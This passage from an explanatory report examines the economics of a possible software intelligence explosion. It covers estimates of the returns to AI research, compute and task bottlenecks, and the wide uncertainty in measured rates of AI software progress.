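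A third problem is that research effort may respond to expected progress. If Stockfish's developers run more tests when they have promising ideas, heavy testing will coincide with rapid progress even if the extra tests contribute little, and the estimate of λ will be too high. If they test more when progress stalls, the estimate will be too low. To separate cause from effect, economists look for an event that affects progress only by changing research effort, such as a technical fault that halts testing for a month. Erdil and colleagues couldn't find a suitable source of such changes with enough data.

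These errors limit how much a longer record can improve the estimate. Suppose measuring the wrong input shifts the Stockfish estimate by 0.2, in an unknown direction. Nine times as much data would cut the standard error from 0.15 to 0.05, but the typical total error would fall only from 0.25 to 0.21.

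## How scarce compute and unautomated tasks move the threshold

Even if we knew r exactly, we still wouldn't know whether progress would accelerate. The threshold for r is 1 only if AI labour alone drives research, so that research input doubles whenever AI labour does. But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and in most fields people still do much of the work. If chips or human labour stay scarce while AI labour multiplies, research input rises more slowly than AI labour. r then has to be higher to compensate, and under some assumptions no value is high enough.

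### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a developer runs N AI researchers and has an amount C of computing power for their experiments. The simplest way to combine the two is a Cobb–Douglas equation, the standard form in growth economics:

R = C^e × N^(1−e).

The exponent e is the percentage by which research input rises when computing power for experiments rises by 1%. Software that is twice as efficient doubles N but, with the stock of chips fixed, leaves C where it was. Research input is then proportional to A^(1−e), and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ(1−e)−β). That exponent is positive, and growth accelerates, if

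(1 − e) × r > 1.

With e = 1/2, r has to exceed 2. With e = 2/3, which is close to some estimates for AI research, r has to exceed 3.

The condition applies to an r that measures the returns to both inputs together. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes the factor 1 − e, so its threshold is still 1. The Stockfish estimate of 0.825, however, measures the returns to tests, which also need computers, so it would have to be reduced before being compared with 1.

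### A second knife-edge

In a Cobb–Douglas equation, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is exactly 1. A tenfold increase in AI labour then raises research input by the same factor whether the chips are shared among a hundred researchers or a billion. That is hard to believe at the extremes, so economists often use a more general form that lets σ take other values. With equal weights on the two inputs it is

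R = [½ × C^ρ + ½ × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and N^ρ shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows. Research input then approaches a ceiling set by computing power while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress must eventually slow down, however high r is. Whitfill and Wu note one exception, which is when β is below zero. But then even a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

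If σ is above 1, AI labour can eventually substitute for experiments. Research input becomes roughly proportional to N, and the threshold for r returns to 1 regardless of computing power's initial weight. So σ = 1 is a knife-edge too. No r is enough when σ is just below 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − e) when σ equals 1, and any r over 1 is enough when σ is just above 1.

The table applies this to finite increases in AI labour, holding computing power fixed and setting both inputs to 1 at the start.

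| σ | Research input when AI labour rises 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.1 | 3.4 | 54 | 7,700 | none |

At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in AI labour gives most of the gain that any increase could. Results differ much less between values of σ close to 1. With 1,000 times as much AI labour, a developer would have only about three times as much research input at σ = 1.1 as at σ = 0.9, even though research has a ceiling at 0.9 and none at 1.1. As with r, values on either side of the threshold lead to opposite limits, but the results take a long time to diverge.

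Along the way, a 1% rise in AI labour raises research input by some percentage, and progress accelerates as long as that percentage times r is above 1. With equal weights, the percentage starts at one half, so progress accelerates at first only if r is above 2. The percentage then falls if σ is below 1. With r = 3, for example, acceleration lasts only until AI labour has doubled if σ is 0.5, but until it has grown about 500-fold if σ is 0.9. A 500-fold increase would be a very large change in the world, even though the acceleration "fizzles" in the limit.

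When σ is above 1, the order reverses. With σ = 1.1 and r = 1.5, progress slows until AI labour has grown about 2,000-fold, and then accelerates. An early slowdown therefore doesn't prove that r is too low for progress to accelerate later.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies split their spending between staff and computing power. When computing power gets 10% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing power to staff by about σ times 10%. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

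The estimate of σ depends on how computing power is measured. When it was measured directly, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.68 after allowing for guesswork in the data. That value would mean researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips. The second specification assumes that researchers need experiments at close to the scale of the best current models, so it divides research computing power by the amount needed to train such a model. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.30 with the same allowance. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but zero is well within the error, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

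The specifications disagree because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Raw computing power got much cheaper, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as it would for a good substitute. Near-frontier experiments got more expensive as models grew, and the companies kept paying for them, as they would for something they couldn't replace.

Whitfill and Wu preferred the second specification and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck. But they changed their minds only slightly, which is reasonable given their data. They had the ratio of research to training compute for only one company in one year, OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to all other companies and years. In the second specification, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends on how staff numbers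 moved with prices, and it might not hold if the number of experiments did change.

Readers of the analysis raised a more basic problem, which is that software that halves the computing power an AI researcher needs may also halve what an experiment needs. The price of effective computing power would then have fallen faster than chip prices, and the first specification would have overstated σ. Whitfill and Wu accepted the point and re-estimated that specification, assuming that software efficiency doubled every eight months. They got σ = 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 1.09, which includes the knife-edge value.

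Yet the correction that brings σ below 1 also changes how σ affects the threshold. If each doubling of software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, it doubles research input whatever σ is, so the threshold for r is 1 again, as if compute weren't scarce. Whitfill and Wu also worked out the case where efficiency in running AI researchers and efficiency in running experiments improve separately. If σ is below 1, the slower kind holds back the faster one, so an explosion normally requires the returns to research to be above 1 for both.

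A lot therefore depends on which experiments researchers need. If they have to test ideas on the largest models, and developers use every gain in efficiency to train more capable ones, each test keeps taking the same share of the chips and better software doesn't allow more tests. A developer could avoid this by experimenting on models of a fixed capability, which need less computing power as software improves. This might work for a while, but nobody knows how long results from such models would remain a good guide.

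The historical data may also be a poor guide because they come from a time when companies could only get more research labour by hiring more people of roughly the same ability. Companies couldn't hire researchers who think 30 times as fast or are much better at choosing which experiments to run, and such researchers might save more computing power than extra staff did.

### Weak links

Inputs other than computing power could also stay scarce. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive. Computers do the arithmetic almost for free, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. Economists call tasks like deciding what to calculate weak links, because production needs all of its tasks and the scarcest ones limit total output.

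Formally, weak links mean an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. The economy-wide condition f > β × (1 − a) assumed that it was exactly 1. With σ below 1, a shortage of human work caps output instead of just slowing growth. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

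*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US output. Infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1% if σ is 0.3 and by 2% if σ is 0.5. The paper then considers machines that are infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of output. Output would rise by just under 20% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if σ is 0.5, and it would more than triple if σ is 0.75. These are one-off gains, and they exclude anything the machines might contribute to research.

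Research also has weak links. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that can spend a fixed budget on people or machines for each task. The speed of progress depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and σ. If σ is 0.5 and AI is infinitely productive at the tasks it can do, his formula implies that a laboratory that has automated half of its tasks progresses four times as fast as one that relies entirely on people. The factor rises to 100 at 90% of tasks and 10,000 at 99%, because the whole budget goes to the few tasks that remain.

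Most of the speed-up therefore comes from automating the last tasks, but automating any fixed share of tasks gives only a finite speed-up. Rising research difficulty then erodes it, as it does when the stock of chips is fixed. Growth explodes only if the share of work left to people keeps shrinking fast enough. So a forecast needs an assumption about the pace of automation as well as a value of r.

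### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate that pace from US history. They divide each industry's work into tasks that either a person or a machine can do. A firm switches a task to machines when that becomes cheaper, and the task then benefits from any improvements in machines.

Official statistics don't record which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing. In the computer industry the figure was 4.2%.

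With σ = 0.3, these figures imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the TFP growth since then would not have happened. The result is sensitive to the measurement, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. The lost share falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, which would largely remove the reason to think that machines drove most of the growth.

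To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. Part of output funds research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output again. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and β to 3, in line with Bloom and colleagues, so r is one third. In their baseline, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

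The strength of this loop decides whether growth explodes, as in the simpler models. In the calibration to private business, 1% more ideas eventually raises output by about 2.85%. A permanent 1% rise in output leads to 1% more research, then a third of a percent more ideas, which eventually raises output by another 0.95%. Because this is less than the original 1%, growth doesn't explode. With the population growing 1% a year, output growth climbs extremely slowly towards a steady 19% a year.

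The threshold for r in this model is therefore 1/2.85, or about 0.35, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.33. All else equal, a β of 3.1 would lower the eventual growth rate from 19% to about 11%, and a β of 2.8 would make growth explosive. Erdil and colleagues' estimate of β for the US economy is far too imprecise to distinguish these cases.

Little of this is visible in the next few decades. In the private-business calibration, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti also try two other versions. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. The three paths are practically the same for the next 75 years.

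In the other calibration, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The loop then has a strength of 2.06, about twice what an explosion needs, but weak links still delay the explosion by decades. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti released the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research as a working paper in November 2026, after several drafts in which the figures changed. The table compares the version they presented in January, the March draft, and Jones's slides from May 2026.

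| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the loop, slow calibration | 1.40 | 0.95 | not given |
| Income above trend in 2040, slow calibration | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Income above trend in 2060, slow calibration | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040, fast calibration | not given | 9.6% | 13% |

Between January and March, Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3, and their main forecast changed from explosive growth to growth that settles down. The forecast for 2060 changed by six percentage points of income. The January version put infinite income about 178 years away, so removing it made almost no difference within the period that most planners care about.

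### How fast machines take over tasks

The slow path depends heavily on the pace at which automation starts. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the strength of the loop,

(yearly improvement of people + x/(1 − σ)) / (yearly growth of output),

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. They put the improvement of people at 0.5% and the growth of output at 3%. Other values of x and σ then give the following strengths:

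| σ | x = 0.85% | x = 1.7% | x = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

Growth doesn't explode for any of these values of σ at half the measured pace, and it explodes for all of them at the computer industry's pace. The outcome depends on σ only in the middle column. In that column, the threshold for σ = 0.3 is a pace of 1.75% a year, just above the 1.7% calculated from ChatGPT's labels.

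The main objection to the paper concerns this point. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts that the low elasticity, by then 0.2, accounts for most of the slowness in the model, but argues that it matters only while the weak links are human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they reflect hardly any of the recent progress in AI.

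*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) adds that in the model an idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion. In a real economy, inventors would concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back, because those would be the most profitable to automate. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI software faster than anything else. Both omissions make the model's acceleration slower than it might be. Correcting them wouldn't remove the weak links, though, because better AI software would still have to lead to machines that can rewire a house before output could grow much faster than the work of electricians.

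*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how much growth forecasts depend on the assumed pace of automation. It considers three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. To get there from 2026, AI would have to take over roughly 15% of the remaining cognitive work each year, several times the pace of even the computer industry.

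Other economists think that even fast progress in AI would be slow to raise economic output. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4–5% as a baseline.

The evidence favours the slower view most clearly for physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings. Each year over the past 50 years, they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't, close to Jones and Tonetti's pace for the whole economy. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will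 take 40 years to reach 10%. Bayesian Investor regards the remaining obstacles as ordinary hardware engineering. If so, AI researchers could make robot prices fall much faster, and reaching 10% would take less than 40 years. The past trend can't show how much less, because people did nearly all of the research behind it.

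## Estimates for AI software and the uncertainty around them

Three studies have estimated r for AI software directly. Their best estimates range from about 1 to 4 before adjusting for a fixed stock of chips, and from about 0.3 to 2 after adjusting for it. All three compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort, so most of the difference between their estimates comes from how they define efficiency and effort.

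### Doubling times and numbers of researchers

Eth and Davidson, in their 2025 report for Forethought, begin with how fast AI software becomes more efficient, which varies widely by field. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months. For translation systems it halved every four to six months, and for systems that play the video game Dota every 25 days, although those figures are rougher and cover shorter periods. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, according to an informal analysis, but some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson choose a figure between these two, six months, for both training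 and running.

The choice of doubling time affects r a good deal. If research effort grew 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff did after the release of ChatGPT, doubling times of 8, 6 and 3.6 months would give r values of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.7.

Eth and Davidson start from the values that Erdil and colleagues estimated for computer vision and four other fields, instead of doing this calculation. They add a rough figure for algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the US grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They warn that this figure is especially shaky.

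Eth and Davidson then make two upward adjustments. The first is for improvements developers make to a model after its main training run, through fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets it use tools. These gains multiply the gains in training efficiency. If each kind of improvement made AI three times as efficient every year, the two together would make it nine times as efficient. That is twice as many doublings, so r would double. The evidence that the two rates are similar is thin. It is an informal estimate by Anthropic, and Epoch AI points out in a 2026 article on software progress that the company gave no reasoning for it. The second adjustment is for new capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss and which Eth and Davidson think could plausibly double r again. After both adjustments, their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4.

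With a fixed stock of chips, the range drops to about 0.5 to 2, partly because researchers could run fewer experiments. Another reason is that computing power grew throughout the period the estimates cover, so researchers could keep picking the easiest ideas at each new scale. With no new scales to explore, ideas might get harder to find more quickly than in the past.

The lower range already allows for scarce chips, so its threshold is 1, which is the range's geometric midpoint. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between 30% and 60%, assuming that the stock of chips stays fixed once AI can do all the research and that nobody steps in to stop it. Their adjustments are judgements, and a reader could reasonably double r once instead of twice, which could put the estimate on the other side of the threshold.

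### Counting papers, and one company's budget

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, relied less on judgement. They used Erdil and colleagues' Bayesian method, extending it to language models. They measured research input by counting published papers that involved deep learning and either language processing or computer vision, and took rates of efficiency progress from earlier studies. Tadepalli lists their results as 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09.

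The range for language models is entirely above 1, but it treats the count of papers as an accurate measure of research input. Language researchers borrowed freely from other fields. For instance, transformers use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that idea owes much to work on computer vision. The count leaves out vision papers that helped language models. It is also a poor measure of the computing power that researchers used.

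Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. If software efficiency grew at a constant rate g_A, then

r = g_A / (e × g_K + (1 − e) × g_L),

where g_K is the growth of computing power for research, g_L is the growth of staff, and e is the exponent on computing power in the Cobb–Douglas equation. They put g_K at 1.3 and g_L at 0.85. These are continuous growth rates, so they correspond to a 3.7-fold and a 2.3-fold increase each year. For g_A they used 1.1, or about threefold a year.

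The remaining parameter, e, should equal the share of research spending that goes to computing power in a competitive market. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, a computing share of 59%. When Ho and Whitfill excluded staff who don't do research but included stock given to employees and a wider set of research costs, the share rose to about 75%. They settled on 67%, which makes the denominator about 1.15 and r about 0.96.

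Because this r measures the returns to staff and computing power together, we have to multiply it by 1 − e, or about one third, before comparing it with 1. The estimates then fall from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, from 1.26 to 0.42 for vision and from 0.96 to 0.32 for OpenAI. Of the two ranges based on paper counts, only the one for language models still extends above 1, and only to 1.07.

With e at two thirds, software progress would have to be extremely fast to reverse this result. In the OpenAI calculation, efficiency would need to grow about 30-fold a year instead of threefold. But if better software made experiments cheaper as fast as it made AI researchers cheaper, the OpenAI estimate would return to 0.96.

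The OpenAI figures also omit research at universities and other companies, although OpenAI's researchers use ideas from both. Ho and Whitfill think staff and computing power probably grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies. A broader measure of research would therefore raise r.

### Two conditions instead of one

The calculations so far assume that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli asks whether software progress could keep accelerating while people still do part of the work, as long as their part keeps shrinking. His model treats research tasks as weak links, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, and holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

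Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of useful work a chip can do on those tasks. Efficiency includes quality, so an AI system that writes better code at the same cost counts as more efficient.

The efficiency returns are the familiar ratio, the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research input. The capability returns depend on the same ceiling as in Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory. If people have to do a share u of the tasks, then however much work AI does on the rest, total research can't exceed

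L / u^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers. With σ at 0.61, the value that Tadepalli uses as his baseline, halving u raises the ceiling about sixfold. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles when research effort doubles:

capability returns = (rate at which u shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input).

A software intelligence explosion requires the returns to efficiency research and to capability research to both be above 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability does, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour hardly grows. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

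### Turning task lengths into a share of research

Measuring the capability returns requires knowing how fast people's share of AI research is shrinking, and there is no public record of that. Anthropic has sorted its research and development work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it publishes only totals.

Tadepalli therefore uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 50% of the time. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days.

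To convert horizons into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He also assumes that, above a certain length, the share of all working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work, about 60% with his baseline of k = 1.31.

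Horizons have grown partly because developers used more computing power for training, which they couldn't keep doing with a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. The horizon grows at a continuous rate of 1.93 a year, so software alone shrinks people's share of research at a rate of

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 ≈ 1.16 a year.

At that rate, AI would take over more than two thirds of the remaining human work each year. Research staff at the leading AI companies grew at a rate of about 0.86. Dividing 1.16 by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 gives capability returns of about 3.45. This estimate is far above 1, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

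The interval is so wide partly because k is uncertain. Tadepalli based the baseline on tasks that took humans longer than four hours, but only 15 of the 96 suitable tasks for which METR had human completion times took that long. When he included all tasks longer than an hour, k fell to 0.52, which would make the capability returns about 1.4 with everything else at its baseline. Data on experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects gave a k of 1.87. The longest completion time in the sample is 18.5 hours, so any estimate for longer tasks is an extrapolation.

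METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while much real research has neither. A model that can do eight-hour tasks of this kind may not be able to do eight hours of real research. The capability returns would be the same if the horizon for messier work started lower but grew just as fast, since only the growth rate enters the formula. If that horizon grows more slowly, 3.45 is too high.

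### Efficiency as the tighter condition

For the growth of efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates. They are listed here with the efficiency returns that each would give on its own:

- **The price of running a model.** The software part of the fall in prices, for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, implies growth of 1.17 a year and returns of 1.36. This estimate gets half the weight because it concerns the cost of running AI researchers, but it covers only a small set of models over a year and a half.
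- **Training language models.** The computing power for a given level of performance fell at a rate of 0.99 a year from 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.15.
- **Training vision models.** The rate was 0.92, which gives 1.07.
- **Training improvements that work equally well at any scale.** The rate was only 0.09, which gives 0.10.

The last three each get a sixth of the weight. The weighted average is 0.92, which gives efficiency returns of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

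Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only capability was fast enough in 37%, only efficiency was in 7%, and neither was in the remaining 7%. The efficiency returns were lower than the capability returns in 80% of draws, so he concludes that efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

The typical draw was less favourable to capability than the baseline, with median capability returns of 2.01 instead of 3.45, because the baseline values of σ and k are both in the upper parts of the ranges Tadepalli drew from. The lower of the two returns in each draw had a median of 0.99, even though each return had a median above 1 on its own. Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between 0.99 and 1.07 with data this uncertain, but the result shows why looking at only one condition makes an explosion seem too likely.

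The 49% is the share of draws that produce a software intelligence explosion, and he also warns against reading it as the probability of one. He chose the ranges for the draws to span the published evidence. No direct estimate of σ exists for AI and human research labour, for example, so he treated all values from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely. A different range would give a different percentage. Tadepalli adds that the data come from past AI development and are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model is correct.

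The simulation also doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could make an explosion much less likely. AI systems with better research judgement than any person could make one more likely, but the model treats better judgement only as extra efficiency. The model also assumes that people always do some share of the tasks, so it can't represent research done entirely by AI.

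### What drives the uncertainty

Tadepalli also calculates how much each input contributes to the uncertainty, which is more useful. Each draw ends in either an explosion or a slowdown, and the variance of that outcome measures how unpredictable it is. Learning only the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance on average, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from how efficiency progress combines with the other inputs. For example, a given rate of efficiency progress may be fast enough for an explosion if research input grew slowly but not if it grew quickly. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

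The growth of research input accounts for only 11% by itself, but this share depends on the narrow range Tadepalli gave it, 0.64 to 1.15 a year. He mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23% a year. Using that figure would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. Counting only the leading companies makes sense if they do nearly all the research that improves their models, but less so if they depend on ideas from elsewhere.

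The data also cover different periods. The figures for staff growth are mostly for the period since late 2022, the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the three estimates from training start in 2012. Tadepalli also assumes that AI contributed only a small share of research over these years. Estimates that use more recent data will have to count the AI systems' own work as research input, which would raise the growth rate of research effort and reduce r.

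The table compares the three studies, whose ranges are defined differently. Eth and Davidson's range is a judgement, Ho and Whitfill's ranges cover 90% of the probability, and Tadepalli's cover 95% of his draws.

| Study | Research effort | Progress | Central estimate | Range | After allowing for scarce experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Researchers in several fields | Efficiency, adjusted for later improvements and new capabilities | none given | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 |
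| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Papers | Training efficiency | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.63 |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | Papers | Training efficiency | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and computing power | Training efficiency | 0.96 | none given | 0.32 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | Staff at leading companies | Average of four efficiency rates | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | not estimated |
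| Tadepalli, capability | Staff at leading companies | Share of research that only people can do | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | not estimated |

The estimate depends more on how experiments are treated than on which study is used. Putting Tadepalli's rate of 0.92 into Ho and Whitfill's formula for OpenAI, and then multiplying by one third, gives only about 0.27. The results of 1.07 and 0.27 use the same rate of efficiency progress and nearly the same growth in staff.

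### A yes-or-no answer from a wide distribution

Suppose three forecasters all accept the spread of Tadepalli's efficiency returns, but one puts the median at 0.9, one keeps it at 1.07, and one puts it at 1.3. The first would say that software is not improving fast enough to meet the efficiency condition, and the other two would say that it is. Their distributions put 41%, 56% and 72% of the draws above 1, respectively. Moving the median from 0.9 to 1.07 therefore reverses the answer but raises the probability by only 15 percentage points.

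Modest changes in how the sources are weighted could move the median that far. If Tadepalli had given his four sources equal weight, the efficiency returns would have been 0.92. If he had left out the lowest one, which is about a tenth of the others, and kept the relative weights of the rest, they would have been 1.26. Both choices are defensible, so the conclusion depends on how the four estimates are averaged.

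The probability changes slowly because the distribution is so wide. Its standard deviation is about 0.44 on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 0.9 to 1.07 is only about 0.4 standard deviations. If better data cut the standard deviation to 0.15, the same step would raise the share of the distribution above 1 from about 24% to about 67%. Forecasters can therefore learn little at the moment from whether the best estimate is above or below 1, but they will learn more as the estimates improve.

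Averaging the sources also hides how much they disagree. Tadepalli bases the spread on the uncertainty within each source, not on the differences between sources. Drawing from the four sources separately, in proportion to their weights, would hardly change the share of draws above 1, at about 57%, but would put about a sixth of the draws close to 0.1. This differs from a single hump around 1 because it would mean that software progress is probably close to the threshold but has some chance of being far below it.

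These percentages are for efficiency alone. The chance that both conditions hold is lower in each case, as in Tadepalli's own results, where it is 49%, compared with 56% for efficiency alone.

### Why measured rates of software progress differ

Published rates of progress for language models vary even more than Tadepalli's four sources suggest. The rate of 0.99 above, or about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and co-authors. Epoch AI reports that, with updated data, the study's 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, gives about 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold, depending on the method. Another 2025 study estimates 16-fold. The Epoch AI article's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2-fold and 50-fold.

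Raising the assumed rate of improvement from threefold to tenfold would roughly double estimates of r, because r compares numbers of doublings, and a tenfold improvement contains about 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold one. This is less than the several-fold increase Epoch AI expects. If research effort grows as fast as in Tadepalli's baseline, r would rise from about 1.3 to 2.7, enough to turn a borderline case into a fairly clear one. But progress may have sped up recently, in which case the higher rate can't be combined with older figures for research effort.

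Few models can be used in these estimates. Researchers need to know how much computing power went into training a model, how capable it is and when it came out, but companies often keep the computing power secret, and tests of capability become too easy within a few years. The simplest method is to pick a level of capability and measure how much less computing power successive models need to reach it, but often only a handful of models qualify. GPT-5 came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 240 million in a year. Epoch AI treats such results as obvious outliers and looks at the median instead.

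Statistical models can use more of the data, but they require assumptions about how computing power, capability and time are related. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. But companies that train the largest models may also have the best algorithms, and a model that ignores this can attribute improvements to the wrong cause. Whitfill has argued that the true rate of software progress could be as much as nine times slower than the study found.

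Estimates of progress in AI software depend on which computing power they count. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. An estimate that counts only the small model's training compute would show a gain of more than 30-fold, even though the small model couldn't exist without the large one. For a software intelligence explosion, this gain is partly real, because smaller models let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. But the fixed stock of chips limits how much compute can go into training the large models that distillation requires.

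Estimates of how running costs change also depend on what researchers count. Tadepalli cites price declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year for a fixed level of performance, but the study he relies on attributes only about a threefold decline to software after removing the effect of better hardware.

Epoch AI thinks much of the gain in AI software efficiency came from better training data instead of better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10-fold a year, software would have become about a million times as efficient in between, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Developers now filter training data heavily, generate it with other models and aim it at the tasks they care about, and companies have spent billions of dollars on it. If Epoch AI is right, the number of people working on algorithms is a poor measure of the effort behind the progress,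 because it leaves out everyone who produces and selects the data.

### Gains that grow with computing power

Improvements like the transformer, which save more computation in larger training runs, make a rate of progress harder to define. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such improvements by experiment. They first trained small transformers with newer components removed to measure each one's effect. Most components saved less than half of the computation. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from switching to transformers, predicted a 22-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was about 8-fold.

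They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced, at several sizes. Within the range they tested, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. Extending the trend to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer. A better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more data multiplied the gain by 3.7. All the improvements that work equally well at any scale multiplied it by only 2.6. The combined gain was about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88% of the logarithm of that gain.

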